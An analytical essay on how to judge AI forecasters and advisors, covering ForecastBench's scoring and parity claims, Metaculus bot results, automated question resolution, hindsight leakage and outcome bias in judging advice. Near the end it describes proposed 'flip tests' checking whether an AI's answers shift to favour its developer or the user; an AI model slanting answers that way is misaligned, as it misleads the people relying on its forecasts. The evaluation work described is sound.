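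A model that scores well against outcomes may still be of little use. If a vendor's model only returned the credit bureau's probability of default, a lender that already pays for that figure would gain nothing, however accurate it was. The best-known test of AI forecasters has the same problem.

### How ForecastBench works

That test is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported the test's most prominent result in July 2026. Superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, answered one round of the test in 2024.

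Each round has 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are market questions, which come from the forecasting platforms Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The other half are dataset questions, which software generates from templates and regularly updated data, such as share prices and economic statistics. A dataset question might be whether a company's share price will be higher in 30 days.

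The organisers build the question set ten days before forecasts are due. For each market question, they include that day's market price, or the crowd's forecast if the platform has no trading. Entrants submit one probability per market question and up to eight per dataset question, each for a different date. Nobody knows the outcomes yet, so a model can't have learned them in training, as the research group Epoch AI points out.

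New entries go first to a preliminary leaderboard, which ranks them on dataset questions after about ten days. After 50 days they join the main leaderboard, which adds market questions. The wait is useful because early rankings move a lot. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, and that three of them had fallen below by mid-April. Even 50 days is short, so a new entry's first ranking depends on questions that resolve quickly.

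Entrants from different rounds answer different questions, and some sets are much harder than others. In a separate comparison of forecasting systems, Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, found that question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variation in performance. ForecastBench therefore adjusts for it. The pseudonymous author Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked through the scoring code and describes the rule for market questions on the main leaderboard:

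adjusted score = (p − o)² − (m − o)²

Here p is the entrant's probability, o the outcome and m the market price on the day forecasts were due. If the price is 30%, an AI system says 20% and the event doesn't happen, the adjusted score is 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05. A negative score means the system beat the market. The adjusted score is Foresight Arena's Alpha Score with the sign reversed. Dataset questions have no market price, so the organisers have to estimate their difficulty in another way.

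The published figure is the Brier Index, on which higher is better:

index = 100 × (1 − √(average adjusted score + C))

C is the market's average squared error over all resolved market questions. Each entry's overall score weights market and dataset questions equally.

### Likely parity, with an old human baseline

In July the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the main leaderboard. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. On market questions it ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no AI system had done before. On the preliminary leaderboard, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

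The institute tested whether each system was as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.14 means that if that system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven.

None of these values shows that the systems are equal to superforecasters, because a test with little data will often miss a real difference. The superforecasters' score on market questions is based on only 57 that resolved. A better test of parity would set in advance the largest gap worth ignoring, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. The institute was fairly careful about this, writing that many of the confidence intervals overlapped substantially and that the results fitted parity better than AI superiority.

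Its most serious caveat is that 39 superforecasters made the human forecasts on a single day in July 2024, and no AI system from 2026 has answered the same questions. The comparison relies on the difficulty adjustment to account for the two-year gap, and the institute acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. If markets have become more accurate since 2024, perhaps because more traders use AI, the comparison could understate the AI systems' skill, because matching the market would be harder now than it was for the superforecasters.

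Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, published eight days after the announcement, objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Good Judgment normally has them work in teams and revise as news arrives, and it cites a randomised trial in which teams outperformed individuals. It also objects that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, need little more than a database. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it loses business if customers believe an AI system is as good. Its objection to the old baseline is still sound, and the institute had already made the same point. The objection about teams is less decisive because, although it shows that superforecasters can do better than their 2024 score, an AI system can also update its forecasts every day.

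The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published any results from it by early December.

### Does anyone beat the market price?

In August, Dominus used the institute's public data to test whether entrants had beaten the market. The analysis covered 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions each. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

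Dominus made the correction with the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false findings among the significant ones to 5%. Without the correction, two entries significantly beat the market: Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median (p = 0.017). Dominus estimates that chance alone would produce about two such results among the entries that weren't clearly worse than the market.

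Dominus nevertheless treats the superforecasters and Cassi as special because other people had singled them out before this analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the human baseline from the start. The argument is weaker for Cassi, which became prominent by topping the leaderboard on much of the same data this analysis uses.

The headline result also needs a correction. The test used the price on the due date as its benchmark, but Dominus describes the benchmark as the price that entrants saw, which was ten days older. On 3,175 questions with both prices, the newer price had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843. Some of the 442 entries may therefore have matched or beaten the price in their question set. If the average difference of about 0.008 also applies to Cassi and the superforecasters, their leads over the older price were about 0.030 and 0.025,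 instead of 0.022 and 0.017. It is still unclear whether anyone convincingly beat the price they started from.

The institute told Dominus that it uses the newer price because entrants on the main leaderboard have search tools and other aids. That seems fair for a system that can look the price up on the day. Even against the older price, 204 of 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no better than they would have by copying that price from the question set, though this comparison is rougher and doesn't include significance tests.

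Murphy reached a similar result with four AI systems on 200 past market questions. None beat the market price by a significant margin. Murphy's own system beat a simple baseline overall, but mainly because of the dataset questions.

Market prices are better benchmarks on some subjects than on others. A study of about one million resolved questions and contracts across 12 fields found that crowd forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas (EconoTimes, *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains*, 2026). An AI forecaster that loses to the market on subjects where prices are accurate might still beat it where they are biased.

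### Accuracy without new information

An entrant can score respectably on market questions by copying the market price. The institute found that forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts. The model submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. About half of the market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so a copied answer usually scores well.

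The organisers also run some models twice on the same questions, with and without the price in the prompt. Dominus calculated that without the price, these models had a median index of 51.5, barely better than the 50 they would get by always answering 50%. With the price, they reached 68.1, but submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so on average the models' adjustments made their forecasts slightly worse.

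Accuracy and added information are therefore different claims. A copied price is accurate and adds nothing, while a less accurate forecast can add something if its errors differ from the market's. Take two events that both happen:

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market price | 60% | 90% | 0.085 |
| AI forecast | 90% | 50% | 0.130 |
| Average of the two | 75% | 70% | 0.076 |

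The AI forecast is clearly worse than the market's, but a user who averages them does better than with the market alone.

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, found this pattern in a system they built at the investment firm Bridgewater. They tested it on 322 past prediction markets, with five forecasts for each. The market's Brier score was 0.111 and the system's was 0.126. The best combination, with about two thirds of the weight on the market and one third on the system, scored 0.106. The 95% interval for the system's weight ran from 0.12 to 0.47, so the system probably contributed something. The interval may be too narrow, though, because the five forecasts for each market share one outcome.

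The test a buyer needs depends on whether the buyer has a market price to work from. A hedge fund that can see the price needs to know whether the advisor improves on it. A lender assessing a café has no market price, so it needs to know how accurate the advisor is without one. Most scores on ForecastBench's market questions don't directly measure either.

The Financial Times compared an AI forecaster, the market and superforecasters on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024. According to Good Judgment, the AI forecaster matched the market, and its explanations cited market-based trackers as a main source. Good Judgment also says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. The Fed normally makes only eight a year, so that record is still short, and it comes from the company that sells the forecasts.

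### A score that fell while the forecasts stayed the same

Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' published index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6. They had made no new forecasts, and their adjusted score was −0.0173 throughout. The change came from C, the market's average error. As harder questions resolved, C rose by 37%, from about 0.056 to 0.077:

April: 100 × (1 − √(−0.0173 + 0.0562)) = 80.3

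August: 100 × (1 − √(−0.0173 + 0.0769)) = 75.6

Indexes from the same day still rank entrants correctly on market questions, but a reader who compared the superforecasters' April index with their August one would wrongly conclude that they had got worse. In April, Good Judgment calculated from the index that the best AI system's error on market questions was about 50% larger than the superforecasters'. The same two adjusted scores would give a gap of 33% with August's value of C.

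Subtracting the market's error is also an imperfect correction. Dominus found that the average forecaster does better relative to the market on questions where the market is unsure, so someone who happened to get many such questions would look more skilled than they were. For the superforecasters this effect was tiny, about 0.0006. Banks avoid both problems by running two models on the same cases, which is a good reason to prefer tests where people and AI systems answer identical questions.

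### Metaculus's bots and professionals

Metaculus compares AI forecasting bots with professional forecasters. It pays a team of ten professionals ("Pros") to answer some of the questions in its bot tournaments. In spring 2026, the Pros and the bots answered the same 99 scored questions. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts so that bots couldn't copy them. It picked the ten bots that did best on the other questions, so luck on the shared ones couldn't help a bot get onto the team. It then combined each team's forecasts by taking the median, or an average for numeric questions.

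For a yes-or-no question that resolves yes, the score is:

100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

Zero means that the teams did equally well. If all the questions were of this type, an average of −20 would mean that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability 18% lower than the Pros did. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the latest score, published on 1 December, along with the earlier ones:

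| Season | Bot team's average score | Significant win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The Pros have won every season, but the last two were very close. The summer result (p = 0.935) is no evidence that either side was better, though it doesn't prove a tie. In spring the 95% interval ran from −4.9 to 2.4, which is consistent with a modest lead by either team. The Pros did better on 64% of the spring questions, but Metaculus notes that the bots' wins were often larger.

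Individual bots are weaker than the team, so a customer who buys one bot shouldn't expect the team's accuracy. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot, and in summer four did. Adding more bots to the team doesn't help indefinitely, since a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.1.

Metaculus let outside developers change their bots during the season, so a bot's record may mix several versions. Metaculus's own 65 bots, which used the same prompt with different language models, stayed fixed. Their records are better evidence about a particular model, but none reached the spring top ten.

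*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places in August in the Metaculus Cup, where bots and people compete individually. De Neufville works with Preseen, which sells AI forecasts and entered the competition. A cup has only about fifty questions, so luck affects its rankings a lot. But the cup and ForecastBench results together make it hard to argue that top human forecasters still have a large lead on questions of this kind.

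### Questions that software writes and resolves

All these tests need more questions than people can easily write. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write them. The agents drafted 14,073 questions about the last months of 2025 from 2,500 texts, mostly news articles. Other agents rejected drafts that looked ambiguous, poor or hard to resolve, and the software then removed duplicates, leaving 1,499 questions. One was whether the US would record at least 2,000 measles cases in 2025.

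Three copies of an agent built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro resolved the questions in January 2026, and a different model settled their disagreements. An expert then checked 100 questions by hand, taking an average of 13 minutes each. At that rate, resolving all 1,499 by hand would have taken about 325 hours.

The expert found that three of the 100 questions had no valid answer. From this, Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 96% of the questions were well formed, with a 95% interval of roughly 92% to 99%. By comparison, Metaculus has had to cancel about 8% of its questions. Other forecasters read 149 of the automatic questions and rejected 12 as ambiguous or flawed, also about 8%. Bosse and colleagues work for FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasting, but they published enough detail for readers to judge the method.

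The software resolved about 95% of the questions correctly. Two of the four errors in the sample were wrong answers, and the other two were questions it should have cancelled. The hardest cases required proof that something hadn't happened. If a search finds no report that the US Treasury added five Venezuelan names to a sanctions list, that may only mean no newspaper covered the change.

### What a 5% error in outcomes does to a score

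Suppose that a share e of outcomes are wrong in the record, at random. If a forecast is a distance d from the true outcome, its squared error is d² when the record is right and (1 − d)² when it is wrong. The expected squared error is:

(1 − e)d² + e(1 − d)² = d² + e(1 − 2d)

For a calibrated forecaster, the average of d is twice the true Brier score, so this becomes:

recorded Brier score = e + (1 − 4e) × true Brier score

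| True Brier score | Recorded, with 2% of outcomes wrong | Recorded, with 5% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect) | 0.020 | 0.050 |
| 0.100 | 0.112 | 0.130 |
| 0.150 | 0.158 | 0.170 |
| 0.250 (always 50%) | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Errors in the recorded outcomes worsen good forecasters' scores most and bring everyone's scores closer together. If 5% of outcomes are wrong, a true gap of 0.05 shrinks to 0.04, and a tester needs roughly 50% more questions to detect it. The ranking stays the same on average.

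In Bosse and colleagues' test, Gemini 3 Pro had the best Brier score, 0.134. If 5% of the questions were resolved incorrectly, its true score would be about 0.105. An error rate of 2% is probably more realistic, because only two of the four errors reversed an answer, and at that rate the true score would be about 0.124. Gemini 3 Pro may also have had an advantage, because the agents that resolved the questions used the same model and might share its mistakes.

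A 5% error rate in recording outcomes would badly distort the record for rare events. Out of 1,000 loans with a true default rate of 2%, a record with that error rate would miss one of the 20 defaults and list 49 of the 980 repaid loans as defaults. It would show 68 defaults in total, so a model with perfect PDs would appear to understate risk by more than two thirds. Anyone who lets software resolve outcomes should have a person check the rare ones first.

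### When a test on past events gives away the answer

Waiting for outcomes is slow, so many developers test their systems on past events, as a lender does when it backtests on old loans. The lender can keep the outcomes from influencing the predictions by using only what each loan file contained at the time, because a formula with a dozen coefficients contains no other information about the loans.

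A language model's training data may include the outcome of the event it is asked to forecast, and no instruction to ignore that outcome is reliable. A search tool may also find the outcome. Alur and colleagues give the example of asking in hindsight whether Alphabet's share price would reach $190 by December 2024. A harmless search for analysis of the share price can return an article that mentions the result. Search engines let users exclude articles after a certain date, but websites often update old pages without changing the date.

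Alur and colleagues estimate that 1.65% of their search results contained later information. The effect on accuracy seemed small. Removing every response that an AI judge flagged changed the Brier score from 0.1159 to 0.1161. Replacing the forecast with an uninformative 50% on every question with at least five flags raised the score only to 0.1166. These checks are incomplete, though, because the judge missed nine of 25 leaks in a sample that the researchers checked by hand.

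Murphy used four safeguards: a date filter on searches, an AI check of each result, a cut-off date on data tools and a block on websites that publish the answers. An audit still found later information in 1.5% of the remaining results. If such leaks occur independently, a system that reads 20 results for a question has a 26% chance of seeing at least one. In practice, leaks probably cluster on certain questions, so fewer questions would be affected, but those would be affected more.

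The surest remedy is to forecast events that haven't happened yet. Alur and colleagues did this for 64 prediction markets in August 2025. Their system scored 0.100 without access to prices and the market scored 0.111, but with so few questions the difference wasn't significant. Without its search tool, the system scored 0.361, much worse than answering 50% every time.

Bosse and colleagues had AI agents research each question in October 2025 and stored the findings. When Gemini 3 Pro came out later, they gave it the stored research and told it that the date was still October. A lender could save its loan files and search results the same way and test each new model on them, as long as the model's training data end before the outcomes occur.

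### The questions users bring

Nearly all these records concern public questions that someone else chose. Organisers need questions with a clear answer, a source that anyone can check and an outcome within months. Users often want help with questions that meet none of these conditions. *Programming Prescience* (Dhawka, Wilson and Head, 2026) reports interviews with bot developers who had trouble judging from tournament results how their bots would do in real use. Good Judgment says that no test measures the earlier work of deciding what to ask.

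When an AI forecaster has no record to check, a user can still compare its answer with others. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander asked FutureSearch's system for the chance that the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. It gave 7%, Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. Nobody can check these forecasts against the outcome for years. Their agreement is encouraging, but all three could have relied on the same published evidence and made the same mistake, like the two credit models that both returned 2%.

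Alexander wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) that AI forecasters now equal or beat top human forecasters on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to learn how the AI forecasters' accuracy declines on other kinds. One of these is the conditional question, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

AI forecasters do well on public questions with the help of news searches and market prices. The lender's café has no market price, and a search for it may turn up only a menu and some reviews, so the advisor would have to rely mostly on the loan file. Its rank on ForecastBench is weak evidence of how well it reads one. The lender can find out only by recording the advisor's PDs for its own applicants and comparing them with its existing model's PDs for the same loans.

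## Scoring advice: recommendations, decisions and overrides

A lender can compare an AI advisor's PDs with actual defaults, but many users want an advisor to tell them what to do. A forecast such as "This customer has a 10% chance of not paying" doesn't by itself imply advice such as "Do not extend credit."

Suppose a small packaging firm is deciding whether to sell a customer $20,000 of goods on credit. The goods cost the firm $14,000, so it gains $6,000 if the customer pays and loses $14,000 if the customer doesn't. With a 10% chance of non-payment, the expected result is:

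0.9 × $6,000 − 0.1 × $14,000 = $4,000

A firm with plenty of cash should probably make the sale, but one that couldn't pay its staff after losing $14,000 might sensibly refuse given the same forecast, or ask for half the money in advance. Advice combines forecasts with the user's aims and a choice among options, so it can be bad even when the forecast is right, for example because the advisor misunderstood the aim or overlooked an option.

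Good advice can also lead to a bad outcome, or bad advice to a good one. If the firm with plenty of cash makes the sale and the customer goes bankrupt, the firm loses $14,000 on a decision that was worth $4,000 at the time.

### Outcome bias

People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its result once they know the result. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 undergraduates to rate the thinking behind each of a list of medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decided to go ahead with a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man. The operation would relieve the man's chest pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students' average rating was 0.85 if the operation succeeded and −0.05 if the man died, although the physician knew the same facts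 in both versions.

Each student rated both the successful and the failed version of each case, and many remembered their first answer and repeated it. Even so, they rated the successful version higher in 44% of all pairs and the failed one higher in 9%. Seven of the last eight students said afterwards that outcomes shouldn't count, but all seven had shown the bias. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people, using separate groups for successes and failures so that nobody could copy an earlier answer. The gap between ratings of successes and failures was 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original experiment.

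Baron and Hershey also found the bias when people learned how a rejected option would have turned out. In another experiment, a man chose between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300. When he took the $200, students rated his thinking at 15.1 on a scale from −30 to 30 if they learned that the gamble would have lost, and at 9.3 if it would have won. A firm that refuses a customer credit and later hears that the customer went bankrupt will probably overrate its advisor for the same reason.

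The firm's owner isn't a reliable judge either, since people show outcome bias even about their own decisions (Lewis and Simmons, 2020).

Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes can still improve someone's beliefs about probabilities over a series of similar decisions, as in a backtest. They also think judging by results is more reasonable when a decision maker has a motive to mislead others about what they knew. Vendors often have that motive. A record made before the outcome removes much of this problem, because it shows what information the advisor had and what it predicted.

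### How banks separate the score from the lending policy

Banks test a credit score against defaults and judge how they use it by profit and loss. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2007), a chapter of its manual for examining credit card lenders, describes both tests. To test the score, examiners can check whether late payment becomes more common as scores get worse. If a chart implies that 1 in 20 customers with a certain score will go bad and the bank finds that 5 in 20 do, the score probably needs recalibrating.

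The cut-off, the score below which the bank refuses credit, is a business decision. Managers weigh the revenue from approving more applicants against the extra losses. Suppose two lenders use the same accurate model and lose $6,000 on each default. One earns $300 on a repaid loan and breaks even at a PD of 4.8%. The other charges more, earns $900 and breaks even at 13%. The first should refuse an applicant with a PD of 8%, and the second should accept the same applicant.

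If 8% of such borrowers default, the model has passed its test at both lenders. But the second lender may then discover that a default actually costs it $12,000, so it loses an average of $132 on each of these loans. It can keep the model, but it needs to stop lending above a PD of about 7%.

Passing one test can also hide a failure on the other. The FDIC calls moving the cut-off one of the most common and easiest responses to a deteriorating model. A lender that keeps tightening its cut-off can hold losses on target while its model gets worse at ranking applicants, and the damage shows up only in the good customers it turns away.

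If an AI advisor outputs only "approve" or "decline", nobody can tell after a bad year whether its estimates of the borrowers' default risk were wrong or it applied a different risk tolerance from the lender's. The lender should therefore ask for the probability of default as well as the recommendation, and store both.

### What banks learn from overrides

Loan officers sometimes override the score. In a high-side override, they decline an applicant who scored above the cut-off, and in a low-side override, they approve one who scored below it. *Model Management Best Practices*, from the credit-scoring company FICO, recommends giving every override a reason code and avoiding vague codes such as "miscellaneous". The Central Bank of Bahrain requires banks to track the performance of overridden cases separately from the rest. The Central Bank of the UAE requires developers and validators to work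 out whether weaknesses in the model caused the overrides. It also forbids banks from ignoring an approved model because its results are commercially unwelcome.

In their 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve and OCC said that a model may need revision if the rate of overrides is high or if overrides consistently improve on the model's results. SR 26-2 doesn't mention overrides.

The second pattern is much stronger evidence than the first. Staff may frequently override a good model because they distrust it or want to lend more. The San Francisco Fed's *Overrides and Second Review Process* suggests another explanation, a mismatch between the scoring system and the lender's own policies. It also warns that inconsistent overrides can lead to unlawful discrimination. The FDIC considers a high volume of overrides equivalent to having no cut-off, but accepts that the rate may rise temporarily when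 a bank introduces a new system.

To find out whether the overrides were right, the lender has to track how the overridden cases turn out. Suppose officers at the lender that breaks even at 4.8% override the model to approve 200 applicants with a PD of 8%. If the model is right, about 16 will default and the lender will lose about $40,800. If only eight default, the loans will earn $9,600. With a correct model and independent defaults, there is only about a 2% chance of eight or fewer defaults, so the officers probably had information that wasn't in the model. If most of the overrides have the reason code "new permanent job", the analysts can add that to the model. If 24 had defaulted, the lender would have had a good reason to restrict the officers' overrides.

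High-side overrides are harder to check because a declined applicant has no loan to repay. FICO suggests approving a small portion of these applicants to see whether they repay.

### Do overrides help? Evidence from bail

Some of the best evidence on overrides comes from US bail hearings, where an algorithm may recommend whether to release a defendant before trial and the judge can disagree. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm.

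*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that the better judges were less likely than the others to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved a violent charge. A model that included this additional information predicted the better judges' decisions more accurately but the other judges' decisions less accurately. The better judges may have been picking out relevant facts that the algorithm lacked. But the sample had only 62 judges, so the better group is very small.

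Other research also casts doubt on the average override. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) cites evidence from several US jurisdictions that judges often override recommendations for release, which raises detention rates. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that Kentucky judges rejected lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. The state had introduced the algorithm as a bail reform, but it widened racial disparities without increasing releases overall.

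People can gain from advice they don't always follow. *Man and machine* describes an experiment by Green and Chen in which participants who saw an algorithm's recommendations predicted more accurately than those who didn't, but less accurately than the algorithm alone.

None of this justifies banning overrides. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) gives two good reasons to allow them, errors in the data and unusual facts about a case. It also points out that courts may have goals other than accuracy, so some overrides may reflect those goals rather than worse forecasts. In one trial, judges followed the algorithm's recommendations 70% of the time. A bank would probably investigate a 30% override rate, but the rate alone wouldn't show whether the problem lay with the algorithm, the judges or the goal.

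It makes sense to track results for each person who overrides an AI advisor, as well as an overall rate. A company might then give more discretion to the few people whose overrides help, once they have enough cases to rule out luck.

### A record for 60 days' credit

The packaging firm's decision shows what such a record needs. The customer, a café chain, wants to pay 60 days after delivery. The firm asks an AI advisor to compare three sets of terms:

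| Terms | Chance the customer accepts | Chance of non-payment if it accepts | Loss if it doesn't pay | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit for 60 days | Already agreed | 10% | $14,000 | $4,000 |
| Half in advance, half after 60 days | 70% | 8% | $4,000 | $3,640 |
| Full payment in advance | 40% | None | None | $2,400 |

It is hard to get a usable probability for each option because an advisor may read the choice of an option as evidence about the circumstances behind it. In an example from FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, Claude Opus 5 put the chance of an AI disaster at 62% if the US paused frontier AI training and 8% if it didn't. The 62% reflected an assumption that Congress would probably pass a pause only after some severe shock, which would also make a disaster more likely, and not a prediction that the pause would cause one. Similarly, an advisor asked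 what happens "if the firm demands payment in advance" might assume that the firm had already heard something bad about the customer.

FutureSearch tells its forecaster to imagine advising the decision maker in person and to treat each option as a separate hypothetical. FutureSearch considers the method suitable when one person is deciding, supplies the context, will decide soon and can't easily reverse the decision. The packaging firm meets all four conditions. But FutureSearch sells the product, and it bases its claim that the method works on a reading of the system's reasoning. Its published track record covers the underlying forecaster, whose ordinary forecasts can be good even if the comparison between options is wrong.

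Before the outcome is known, the firm writes down the following:

| Entry | What the firm records |
|---|---|
| Date and system | 1 June 2026, with the advisor's exact version, instructions and documents |
| Question | On what terms should we sell this customer $20,000 of packaging? |
| Options and probabilities | The three sets of terms above, with the advisor's forecasts for each |
| Horizon | Delivery on 5 June, payment due on 4 August, and non-payment if any money is still owed after 3 September |
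| Source of resolution | The firm's order book and bank statements |
| User's aim | Highest expected profit, with at most a 5% chance of losing more than $5,000 |
| Advice given | Ask for half in advance |
| Action taken | Full credit (an override, because the owner has seen the customer's new catering contract) |

The customer pays in full on 20 August, 16 days late but within the horizon. The 10% forecast of non-payment gets a Brier score of 0.01. The forecasts for the other two options get no score, because the firm never offered those terms.

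The advice needs a separate check, using only what the record contained on 1 June. Full credit had a 10% chance of losing $14,000, which exceeded the owner's limit. Of the two remaining options, half payment in advance had the higher expected profit. If the forecasts were sound, the advice was therefore right for this aim. The owner made $6,000 by ignoring it and may now think the advisor is too cautious, but that would be outcome bias. The override counts as one success in the firm's override log, but it is informative only alongside many other overrides.

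The firm can also test the advisor's reasoning without waiting for September. Helzner (2026), in *Evaluating AI Decisions Under Uncertainty*, distinguishes between asking whether decisions match outcomes and asking whether they follow a stated standard, such as choosing the option with the highest expected value. Suppose the firm removes its limit on losses and leaves the other forecasts unchanged. Full credit is then the best option as long as the chance of non-payment, p, satisfies:

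$6,000 − $20,000 × p > $3,640, or p < 11.8%

The firm can give the advisor the same case with p set at 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%. The advice should switch from full credit to half payment in advance between 10% and 15%. If it never changes, the advisor isn't using the probability. An advisor with terrible forecasts can still pass this test, so the test can supplement outcomes analysis but can't replace it.

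The 11.8% threshold also shows which forecasting errors matter. If the true chance of non-payment is 5%, the 10% forecast is too high, but the advice stays the same. If the true chance is 17.5%, full credit is worth only $2,500, and a firm without the loss limit gives up $1,140 on each sale by choosing full credit.

Finding such an error takes many sales. Suppose the advisor gives a 10% chance of non-payment for each of 120 independent sales on full credit, and 21 customers don't pay, when 12 were expected. Z is then about 2.7, which is strong evidence that the forecasts are too low. But a small firm that makes 15 such sales a year would need eight years to collect 120. Firms that use the same version of an advisor would do better to pool their records, if they define non-payment the same way.

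### Advice about health, careers and policy

The bypass case is harder to score than trade credit. An advisor that recommends the operation can state the chance that the patient survives for 30 days or returns to work within six months, and hospital records or the employer can confirm whether each happened. "Life expectancy rises from 65 to 70" is an average, so one patient's death can't confirm or refute it. No outcome can show whether relief from pain and five more years are worth an 8% risk of dying now. That depends on the patient, so the record needs to include what the patient said beforehand about this tradeoff.

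*Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, gives examples from careers and policy. In one, a product manager at the bank Monzo feels restless and asks about other options, perhaps starting a company. An advisor could forecast whether the manager will find a new job within six months, or whether a new company will have ten paying customers within a year. It could also forecast how the manager will answer a fixed question in a year, such as "Would you make the same choice again?" That answer can be dated and recorded, but a manager whose company failed for reasons nobody could foresee may well say no even if the decision was good.

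The most valuable part of Forethought's suggested reply to the manager is a question about what is causing the restlessness. The question can't be scored because it doesn't predict anything, but the answer might change which options are worth forecasting.

In the policy example, an aide to a US senator asks which two or three of about a dozen health bills to prioritise. The advisor can forecast whether each bill will pass by the end of the session, and the congressional record will show which ones did. It could also forecast the senator's poll ratings under each choice, but her ratings would also reflect many other events. Whether a pandemic preparedness bill deserves priority over a popular one depends on how the senator values a rare, enormous benefit against her own re-election.

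An advisor limited to scorable claims would leave out much of this and would have a reason to favour short horizons and measurable results. Asked about careers, it might discuss salary in detail and ignore whether the work was worthwhile. *Bloomberg terminals for the rest of us*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that forecasting is good at answering questions but doesn't decide which ones matter. These omissions could be serious because an accurate answer to the wrong question can make a user more confident in a bad plan.

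It is better for the advisor to speak freely but mark which of its statements are forecasts. The user can then score the forecasts and see how much of the advice they covered. A career advisor's excellent record of forecasting job offers is some reason to trust its next forecast about job offers, but very little reason to trust its opinion on whether to leave a job.

### Forethought's proposals

Forethought has made several proposals for checking whom to trust. Reliability tracking, from its *Design Sketches* (2025), is the closest to a track record. A browser tool would collect a public figure's or organisation's past statements, sample and date them, and sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises. A language model would check the predictions against what happened and the factual claims against primary sources. Readers would see a rating for each type of statement and could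 examine the method. Forethought estimates that assessing one person would cost between a few cents and a few hundred dollars.

For AI systems, Forethought proposes "epistemic virtue evals", a public set of tests with regular rankings. Some would measure how well calibrated an AI's probabilities are. Others, called "flip tests", would change one detail of a question, such as which company is involved or what the user seems to believe, and check whether the answer shifts in favour of the developer or the user. A lender could run a flip test on its own advisor by hinting in half the files that the loan officer wants to approve the loan.

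Forethought lists many of the difficulties itself, including vague claims, for which its best guess is to average over the plausible interpretations. This is fairly generous to people who are vague on purpose, since a forecast with two plausible meanings would earn half the credit if only one of them came true. Unlike a reader judging a politician, a customer can require an AI advisor to specify beforehand what its forecasts mean.

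For controversial subjects, Forethought suggests letting users choose which sources they trust, or marking the claims as controversial. Letting users choose could give the same speaker a good record with one reader and a bad one with another, which would weaken the incentive to be accurate. Forethought also worries that people would protect their ratings by making boring claims or deleting old ones, and proposes tracking both. But public statements are a selected sample even if nobody deletes anything, since people can keep doubtful forecasts to themselves. A log of every answer an AI advisor gives would avoid that problem. The remaining worries are whether people would use and trust the ratings, and whether those with bad ratings would sue.

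Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026), a later piece on strategic awareness, proposes a tool that turns a loose question, such as how good UK AI will be in two years, into several precise ones and forecasts each. The tool would explain how the precise questions might differ from what the user meant, and might warn about subjects where its record is weak. This seems the most practical of the proposals for AI advisors. The warning would need a separate score for each subject, and these scores would often rest on very few outcomes. Forethought also recognises that people could trust such tools too much.

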